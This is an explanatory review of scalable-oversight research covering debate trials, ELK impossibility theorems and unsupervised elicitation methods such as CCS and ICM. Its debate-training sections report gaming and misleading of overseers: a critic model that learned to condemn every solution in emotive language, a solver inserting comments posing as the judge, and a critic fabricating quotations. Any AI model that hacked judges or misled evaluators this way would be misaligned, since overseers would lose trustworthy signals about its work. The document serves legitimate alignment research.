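Scalable oversight has to keep working as models improve, so the trend matters more than any single score. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) compared four games between an overseer and a stronger system: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for malicious code and a war game. It used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times for every loss. For a given difference in rating, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. A single rating can't show whether the overseer fell behind in information, computation or concepts. The paper also considered chains of oversight, in which each system oversees one that is somewhat stronger.

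The trials with model judges don't show a steady decline either. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped judges most when they were somewhat weaker than the debaters, and that it harmed the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters. Carro and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern among model judges but not among people. The gap between judge and debater was probably largest for their human judges, who still benefited. The researchers treat this comparison as tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and people differ from small models in many other ways. For example, someone who has never heard of mirror molecules may still be better than a small model at noticing when a speaker avoids the question.

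### Why known answers limit these trials

To score a judge, researchers must know the right answer. In the trials above, the answer came from the person who wrote the question, published sources, domain experts or a test that a program could run. Someone could therefore have explained it in terms people understand and taught the judge any missing concepts, such as the law of evidence, which the freelancers didn't know.

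Many of these trials use a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than a non-expert judge but less capable than an expert. The judge works with the model to reach an answer, which is checked against the expert's. The design stops working once the model knows more than the expert. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gave the example of asking an AI for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. If nobody understands the science, it is hard to give useful feedback on the report, and nobody can supply the answers needed to test a judge of it.

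Even simple questions can have doubtful answers. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and estimated from the debaters' comments afterwards that a perfect reader would pick it only about 92.5 per cent of the time. The statements in the Carro study came from the researchers' own reading, and no experts checked them.

Eliciting latent knowledge requires distinguishing a direct translator from a human simulator. Even a perfect score for the judge in these trials wouldn't let us do that, because both would argue for the same side on every question. They would differ on a case like the transistor attack, but nobody could mark the judge's answer.

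A better test could determine the correct answers by measurement instead of relying on anyone's understanding. A laboratory can determine a protein's shape by experiment, even though nobody can fully explain AlphaFold's predictions. Before the laboratory has its result for a new protein, two copies of a similar model that can argue in words could debate which of two shapes the protein takes. Biologists would judge the debate. If they did better with the debate than by accepting the model's own prediction, debate would have helped them judge better despite a real concept gap. None of the trials described here did this. Such a test would still cover only knowledge that someone can eventually check, not what Christiano called inaccessible information.

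Researchers can also control how much more the debaters know than the judge by inventing the subject matter. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a trial that varied this gap, using page-length descriptions of fictional subjects and a smaller model as the judge. Varying knowledge separately from model size could help show which difference causes a failure. An invented world could also contain a pattern that a model learns from thousands of examples but that nobody states in words.

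The comparisons need improving too. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the usual debate experiments don't generalise to other methods of oversight, and proposes a common framework for evaluating oversight methods. Recchia and colleagues want judges to know the model's own answer before the test begins, since overseers often will, and want to check whether a method still works as the questions get harder. It would help to report how many of the model's wrong answers the judge caught separately from overall accuracy, because a judge who always agrees with a good model can have high accuracy without catching any.

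Finally, the debaters need to be better at lying. In most of these trials, researchers assigned the false claim to a model trained to be honest. A debater trying to win would look for the claims the judge is most likely to get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the worst ones, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

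## What a model learns from a judge who can be wrong

A model trained on a judge's verdicts gets many thousands of chances to discover what the judge will accept, so it can learn which mistakes the judge makes. It may still end up reporting what it knows, depending on what kind of mistakes they are and whether an opponent can stop the model from exploiting them.

### A weather reporter in a causal diagram

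In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) made mathematical the ELK report's informal argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. They use causal influence diagrams, which show each fact about a situation as a circle, each decision as a square and the reward as a diamond. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker can see that fact.

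Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather after reading a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, sunshine has its own circle, with arrows to the measurements because it affects them. No arrow runs from sunshine to the system's decision, since the report has no reading for it, but the system can infer from the measurements whether the sun was shining. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward either, because the developers don't observe it and so can't make the reward depend on it directly. They can reward correct answers about temperature and hope that the system will also give its best guess about the sun.

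The diagram can also represent a change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers about wind against a second weather station. The system should then stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it responds to every such change in the way that earns the most reward, a standard no real model meets.

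They also give honesty an exact definition. If the system observes O, the answer y about sunshine Y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | O) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | O)

for every other possible answer y′, using the system's own probabilities. A system that puts the chance of sunshine at 60 per cent, rain at 20 and fog at 20 is honest if it says the sun is shining, even on a day when it turns out to be foggy. For a sufficiently capable system that observes enough to work out the answer, honest and true answers are the same. Developers might therefore hope to get honesty by rewarding truth.

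### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The difficulty comes from the evaluator, who decides which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram and give the system a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 when it doesn't. A system that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator. The ELK report's human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

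According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluator sees only the temperature and assumes that the sun shines on any day above 20 degrees. Over 1,000 days of training, this assumption is wrong on 60 warm, wet days. A system that takes the rainfall into account and answers correctly every time scores 940, while a simulator scores 1,000 by matching the evaluator's judgements. As with the mislabelled vault videos, random mistakes would not give the simulator this advantage.

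The other theorem, which gives the paper its title, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose every warm day in training is sunny. The honest system and the simulator then both earn 1,000. If the developers later use either system in a region where it rains on some warm days, the honest system will say on those days that the sun is not shining, and the simulator will say that it is. If the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable system over another, it may produce either one.

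Friedl and colleagues give a similar example, in which an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. Only a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice would show which of the two a system had become.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a perfect training record can't make us certain that a system is honest. It doesn't give the probability of honesty, and it would still hold if training produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000. It also assumes that training favours none of the systems that earn full reward over the others. Real training does favour some, because networks learn some functions much more easily than others. Several of the ELK report's proposals try to use this kind of preference to favour honesty, for example by penalising a reporter for using more computing time. The theorem doesn't rule out these proposals, but their supporters have to show that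 the preference does favour honest systems.

The theorem about learnable mistakes has a firmer conclusion but needs a much stronger assumption. It assumes a robustly capable system, which earns as much reward as the evaluator's verdicts allow and so, by definition, exploits every mistake it can predict. A real model might stay honest and forgo the reward on 60 days in 1,000. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly training would discourage that honesty.

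Both theorems apply to debate, since Friedl and colleagues see no reason to limit the evaluator to a person. It could be a judge who has heard a debate, or an amplification tree. If the evaluator's verdicts were right in every possible circumstance, predicting them would be the same as telling the truth. Hardly any real evaluator meets that condition, because the possible circumstances include jammed gauges and fake video. A better debate protocol would reduce the number of cases in which an honest system and a simulator give different answers, but it would not favor honesty in the cases that remain.

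The theorems don't model the computation gap, where a judge has all the facts but can't finish the reasoning, which is the problem debate was mainly designed to solve. Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone makes the best possible use of what they observe and believe. In the formal version, the evaluator also has a correct picture of how the world works, so it makes mistakes only because of an information gap, meaning there is something it can't observe. The theory also excludes the concept gap by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

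The theorems cover training that depends only on what a model does, not methods that also use its internal states.

If debate trains a model to be honest, that honesty has to carry over to cases where nobody is checking. The trained model answers most questions with no judge present and no reward to gain, and in the usual plan for debate, users take its opening answer. Auctions can reward honesty without this problem. When the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues argue that this works because the winner receives the object.

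### Early experiments on training

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training from human feedback could make language models better at misleading the people who judged them. According to Lang and Forré's summary, judges with limited time or skill to assess answers and programs were misled into thinking the models performed better than they did. This is good evidence that the problem exists. But the models are now old and the judges had no help from an opposing model, so we can learn little from the result about whether debate can solve the problem.

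The first attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success by training a model in debates against itself. They expected judges to be more accurate with better debaters, as long as the debaters' skill at refuting arguments grew along with their skill at making them. Each question was about a story and had two possible answers, and the researchers assigned a debater the wrong answer half the time. The experiment could show that judges did better with trained debaters, but not that training led a model to choose better answers, because the debaters did not choose which answer to defend.

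### Critics that learned to condemn everything

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answers. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, criticised the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the criticism and the critic responded before the judge decided. The judge was either the same Qwen model or a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

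The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer. One, which they expected to work best, rewarded the proposer for matching the known answers. The other had no critic and rewarded the proposer whenever the judge accepted its solution.

The share of correct solutions rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the known answers. With the strong judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

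In the longer debates with the weak judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic was winning by exploiting the judge's errors, which is judge hacking. It had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to say in its first statement that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared more slowly with the strong judge.

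The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its good work, probably because the training program compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. In a group with four of each, the average acceptance rate is 12.5 per cent, which is 7.5 points below the rate for correct solutions. The gap would be the same if the judge accepted 80 and 65 per cent. The proposer can therefore learn from a very harsh judge, but only while the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

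Wells and colleagues suggest that this might be acceptable if developers care only about the proposals, but they still regard the hacking as perhaps their most important finding. They blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected and always gave it the last word. Developers could penalise the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless criticism, or have both sides make their final statements at the same time. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or just lead to subtler tricks.

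The researchers' evidence is preliminary. It comes from a single set of runs with one random seed. They put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic, and they did not compare the trained critic with one that stayed the same throughout.

### Debate against a judge alone

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind gave a more hopeful result. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own and was not trained. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the experiment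 mainly tested the computation gap.

In the comparison runs, Alice solved a problem and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate runs, Bob wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge decided. The same network played Alice and Bob. The researchers asked the judge for eight separate verdicts each time. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The correct answers did not affect the reward, but the researchers used them to measure the effect of training.

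Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy reached a peak and then fell. This is the usual sign of reward hacking. The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

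Suppose Alice gives 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between correctness and acceptance is then about 0.69. Later, Alice learns to write more persuasively but still gives 70 correct answers, and the judge accepts 68 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones. Someone who saw only the rewards would conclude that training was going very well, because the number of accepted answers has risen from 69 to 95, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.15.

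In the real runs, Alice's methods were crude. She learned to add comments to her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

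| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The researchers consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points. Developers need debate most for tasks with no answer key, where they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so could not stop training at that point.

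The difference in peak accuracy is probably real, but it is based on only three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with known answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Learning was also slower with debate. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, was a quarter of the usual one, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. This might explain some of the delay in judge hacking, but slower learning alone would not explain the higher peak, or why accuracy levelled off and stayed there.

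A further experiment suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. The researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems. Models trained on correct answers did much better on the problems they had seen than on new ones. For models trained on the judge's verdicts, the gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem. That makes the evaluation simulator a more plausible outcome of real training. A trick that works on one problem will often work on the next, so the model doesn't have to predict every verdict, as it does in the theorem.

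### What kept the critic under control

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Their word limits worked, but a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

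Even with the limits, Bob was not honest. He was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He behaved the same way when he was instructed to attack the solution as strongly as he could, because the reward had overridden the instructions.

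Both features that Wells and colleagues blame for judge hacking were present in this experiment. Bob earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and he had the last word. These features alone therefore can't be enough to cause a collapse. One likely reason for the different result is that each turn in the Wells experiment could run to several hundred words. Another is the quality of the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and claim that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him.

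Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Accuracy came close to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply, although Alice wrote some of her replies in capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, also found that more rounds reduced judge hacking. They generated many answers and kept those the judge scored highest, without training the models. This imitates some of the effects of training with less compute.

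The two groups disagree about whether Bob, the critic, has to learn. Gould and colleagues found no clear difference between improving both Alice and Bob and improving only Alice against an unchanging Bob. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an unchanging Bob did no better than training with the judge alone, and they concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice. This matters because the original argument for debate relied on Bob getting better at exposing lies as Alice gets better at telling them. If an unchanging Bob works just as well, the benefit so far comes from having any second opinion, and may not last once Alice has learned his weaknesses. Selecting the best of many answers may also be too weak a form of optimization to reveal the difference.

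Kenton and colleagues then tested whether Bob struggled to recognise errors or to persuade the judge. They stopped training Alice and rewarded Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to say whether Alice was right fairly well, but he improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. His trouble convincing the judge of errors he could often recognise is a mild version of the diamond vault, where both debaters know about the fake and neither can prove it. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

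The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training with debate or with the judge alone soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about its usual peak. But when the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, training did not correct him, and he kept inventing errors. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned its own aim might be much harder to change than one following an instruction.

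Two simpler remedies failed. Asking Alice to write her solution as short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to hacking sooner than showing one at a time, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Comparing two answers is the standard method in training from human feedback, so this result is some evidence against that method, at least when the judge is a weak model.

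Like the trials without training, these experiments used problems with known answers, so they can't show whether a model would report a fact that no debate could convince the judge to accept.

### Random and systematic error

A judge makes a random error when tired, distracted or careless, and might decide correctly if asked again. A systematic error has a cause that other judges share and a debater can predict, such as a popular misconception or a preference for long answers. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction between noisy and learnable mistakes.

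Suppose a panel votes on a yes-or-no question and its members decide independently. On an ordinary hard question, random errors leave each judge right 60 per cent of the time. On a question that involves a common misconception, each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. The chance that the majority is right changes with the size of the panel:

| Number of judges | Ordinary hard question | Question with a common misconception |
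|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When judges decide by majority vote, adding more of them removes random errors but leaves the errors most people share. If most people are wrong about a question, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Averaging scores has the same limit. If every judge tends to give long answers two extra marks out of ten, the average of a thousand judges' scores will include those two marks.

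Systematic errors do more harm in a debate than in an ordinary survey, because a debater can look for them. Alice can build an argument whose only false step is one the judge wrongly believes. When Bob points to that step, the judge rules against him. A dishonest Bob can attack a sound argument at a step the judge wrongly doubts. Suppose the judge has misconceptions about a random 5 per cent of the possible steps. A judge tested on typical steps would seem about 95 per cent reliable, but a debater who can choose among 100 steps has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding one to exploit.

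A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to train a model on that judge's decisions. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata similarly argues that judges must be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards.

### Juries and other remedies

In 2025, Irving suggested using several judges, and Voudouris, Witte and Akata later proposed juries of judges who differ from one another. Diversity helps because people with different backgrounds may have different misconceptions. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 5 per cent of questions. If they are wrong on different questions, at least two of them are right every time, so the majority is too. But if all three share a misconception that affects 2 per cent of questions, the majority is wrong on those, and a debater trained against this jury would learn to exploit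 that misconception.

The choice of jurors therefore matters more than their number. Three copies of one model are a poor jury, and in the trial by Carro and colleagues, discussion helped only panels that mixed models. Open questions include how much weight to give a confident juror, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Even a well-chosen jury can't supply a concept that none of its members has. If nobody knows the physics behind an attack on the vault's camera, jurors from every background will believe the picture.

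Another approach is to change what people judge in a debate. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both the institute's debate safety case and a research agenda from Anthropic identify systematic human error as a weak point. In the safety case, debate is a less demanding substitute for M, the imaginary process that consults a simulated judge on every branch of an argument. Any mistake in M carries over to debate, so the remedy has to change M. Its designers can choose whether it includes counterarguments, when it consults a person and how the judges are trained. UK AISI expects such changes to only partly reduce the problem.

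Buhl and colleagues suggested one such change, a rule that would let a debater block questions that people tend to get wrong. But a liar could block the one question that would expose the lie. The rules would have to limit how many questions each side could block, or direct the debate towards the same conclusion by another route.

Both remedies would work better if researchers knew more about how judges go wrong. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call for a research programme on human supervision and list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks. The others are contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and checks that need expertise people lack. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, proposes using methods from cognitive science to model judges' biases in tests of debate. This helps only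 if researchers find a bias before the debaters do, and training gives the debaters far more attempts than researchers get.

Lang and Forré propose using what is known about a judge's mistakes to reinterpret the judge's feedback. They suppose that the judge sees certain features in a model's behaviour, places a value on each, and gives a score equal to the total. The judge's values may be sound even when the judge is wrong about which features are present. If developers know what the judge believed, they can work out those values and apply them to the features that were actually present.

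The robot hand that was only in front of the camera seemed to be grasping the ball. Suppose an evaluator gives that video 10 points, believing that the hand is both near the ball and holding it. The same evaluator gives 2 points to a video in which the hand is plainly near the ball but not holding it, so being near must be worth 2 points and holding the ball 8. The hand in the first video was also near the ball but not holding it, so the training program should change that video's score from 10 to 2.

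This calculation needs the second video. Without it, we couldn't rule out that the evaluator gave all 10 points for being near the ball, in which case the trick would keep its full reward. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the videos cover enough different combinations of features.

The correction works for both random and systematic errors, but developers have to know what the evaluator believed and which features were really present. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace an exact list of the evaluator's own if a simple translation connects the two, and they suggest building that set from a large pretrained model. In a simulation, the program can look up whether the hand held the ball. In the diamond vault, only the predictor contains information about whether the diamond is a fake, so to make the correction, developers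 would need the fact they were trying to get the model to report.

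## Finding what a model knows without human answers

Several groups have tried to find out what a model knows without asking people for the answers. If this worked on questions that people can't judge, human judgement would no longer limit what can be learned about a model's knowledge.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did not use human feedback because raters can reward errors they don't notice, and they expected the same problem with larger models. Models might even learn to lie to evaluators about their own bad behaviour. Burns and colleagues knew of amplification and debate but thought it unclear how far these methods could extend human supervision.

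Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. It looks for a pattern in them that behaves as truth should:

1. Researchers turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't separate the two groups.
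3. A probe, which is a small function with adjustable weights, turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that the text is true.
4. A training program adjusts the probe to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

Let p⁺ be the probe's number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its number for the "No" text. The loss for one question is

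[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, since one of the two should be close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25. A probe that gave 0 to everything would have a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. The loss reaches 0 only when the probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other. To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

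"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct answers. The probe's higher score shows that the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

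The researchers also put a list of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. The model seems to have known some of the answers it got wrong, but a list of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test a model that was actively lying. They also pointed out that CCS can work only if a model assesses the truth of a sentence while reading it, and nobody knows exactly when models do that.

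### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking many properties other than truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z, a probe can give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss is exactly 0, the lowest possible value. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find this probe, because what training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations.

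In one experiment, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Two simpler unsupervised methods and many of the CCS probes then sorted the reviews by the added word, and accuracy on whether the review was favourable fell to chance. In another experiment, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes matched her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt were the same. In a third, the prompt only explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then matched Alice's answer.

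Farquhar and colleagues expected better consistency tests to rule out features like the "banana" one, but not features that represent someone's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a network predict text from the internet, and a coherent set of beliefs passes the same tests as the truth. If the diamond in the vault is really a fake and the question is whether the diamond is there, a probe that acts as a direct translator gives a probability of 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", while one that acts as a human simulator gives 1 and 0. Both have a loss of 0, so they tie as they do in ELK, even though this method uses no human labels.

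### Quirky models

A model trained to give wrong answers on cue is a useful test case because researchers know it could have answered correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, the error was to accept an answer only if its first digit was one too high, so for 31 + 24 the model learned to accept 65 and reject 55.

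The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates an overseer who can check easy answers and wants the truth about hard questions that the model answers falsely. The best probe, which had learned from correct labels, recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those in training. CCS recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 per cent when trained on everything, which is how one would want to use it if nobody knew which answers to trust.

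These results are good evidence that knowledge can remain inside a model whose output contradicts it, especially in the middle layers. However, the training that produced Bob's errors changed each model only slightly. A model that had learned from misled judges throughout its training might store its knowledge differently.

All three studies date from 2022 and 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. The aim of CCS, finding what a model knows without human answers, has held up better than the method.

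### Labels that a model writes for itself

In unsupervised elicitation, a model labels its own training examples and then learns from the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their algorithm internal coherence maximisation, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

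To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the total is about −0.42. If it can only guess, at 0.5 each, the total is −2.77. Labels are easy to predict from one another when they all follow one idea the model understands, such as whether the mathematics is right. They are also easy to predict when they are all "true", so the score also penalizes contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to one sum "true". The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

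Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others. It may pick one that already has a label, so early mistakes can come up again.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the combinations that would be consistent and keeps the one with the best score.
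4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. When the search ends, developers train the model on the finished labels.

With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 1 has a 90 per cent chance of being accepted at the start and about a 46 per cent chance after 1,000 rounds. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels.

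The researchers compared training on these labels with training on labels from other sources. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Source of the other labels | Trained on the other labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to school mathematics problems | Answer key | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recognise common misconceptions | Answer key | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
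| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | Crowd workers | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guess which of two blog posts a man wrote | Bloggers' own profiles | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

The last row bears most directly on the limits of debate. People guessed the writer's sex correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The model's judgement, like the violin dealer's, would probably be hard to defend in a short argument, and ICM elicited it without one. But the model's training data probably included many blogs whose writers said whether they were men or women, so people may have supplied the answers in another form.

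Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", then trained a reward model on the labels. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standard of a good reply and can't show improvement on it.

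ICM fails when the wanted concept isn't already salient to the model. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing.

### Tests of unsupervised elicitation in 2026

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods came close to ICM's results. On the mathematics and helpfulness tasks, taking the model's first guesses, removing the contradictions and training on the rest was almost enough to match ICM. One of the researchers, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM.

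They had trouble reproducing the original results as well. With the published code, the accuracy of the labels for helpfulness rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop. The test of misconceptions also leaked information, because the consistency rule revealed which answers to a question shared a label. If every answer offered was wrong, the algorithm could recognise one absurd answer and label the rest correctly. Using ten times as many training examples raised accuracy by about ten points when the labels were correct, but mostly didn't help the simple unsupervised methods. They did not test ICM itself at that size.

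Ordinary benchmarks overstate how well these methods work if truth is the most prominent feature in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which other features are more prominent than truth. They tested CCS, several other probes and a less compute-intensive method called bootstrapping, in which a model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next. Bootstrapping is a reasonable substitute for ICM, though not the same algorithm.

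When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a politician's claim was factually correct, nearly all of them sorted the claims by political leaning. The researchers also mixed mathematics with statements of political opinion, about which a good method should be unsure, but the methods were about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues had predicted, because the method had found a coherent set of human opinions instead of the truth.

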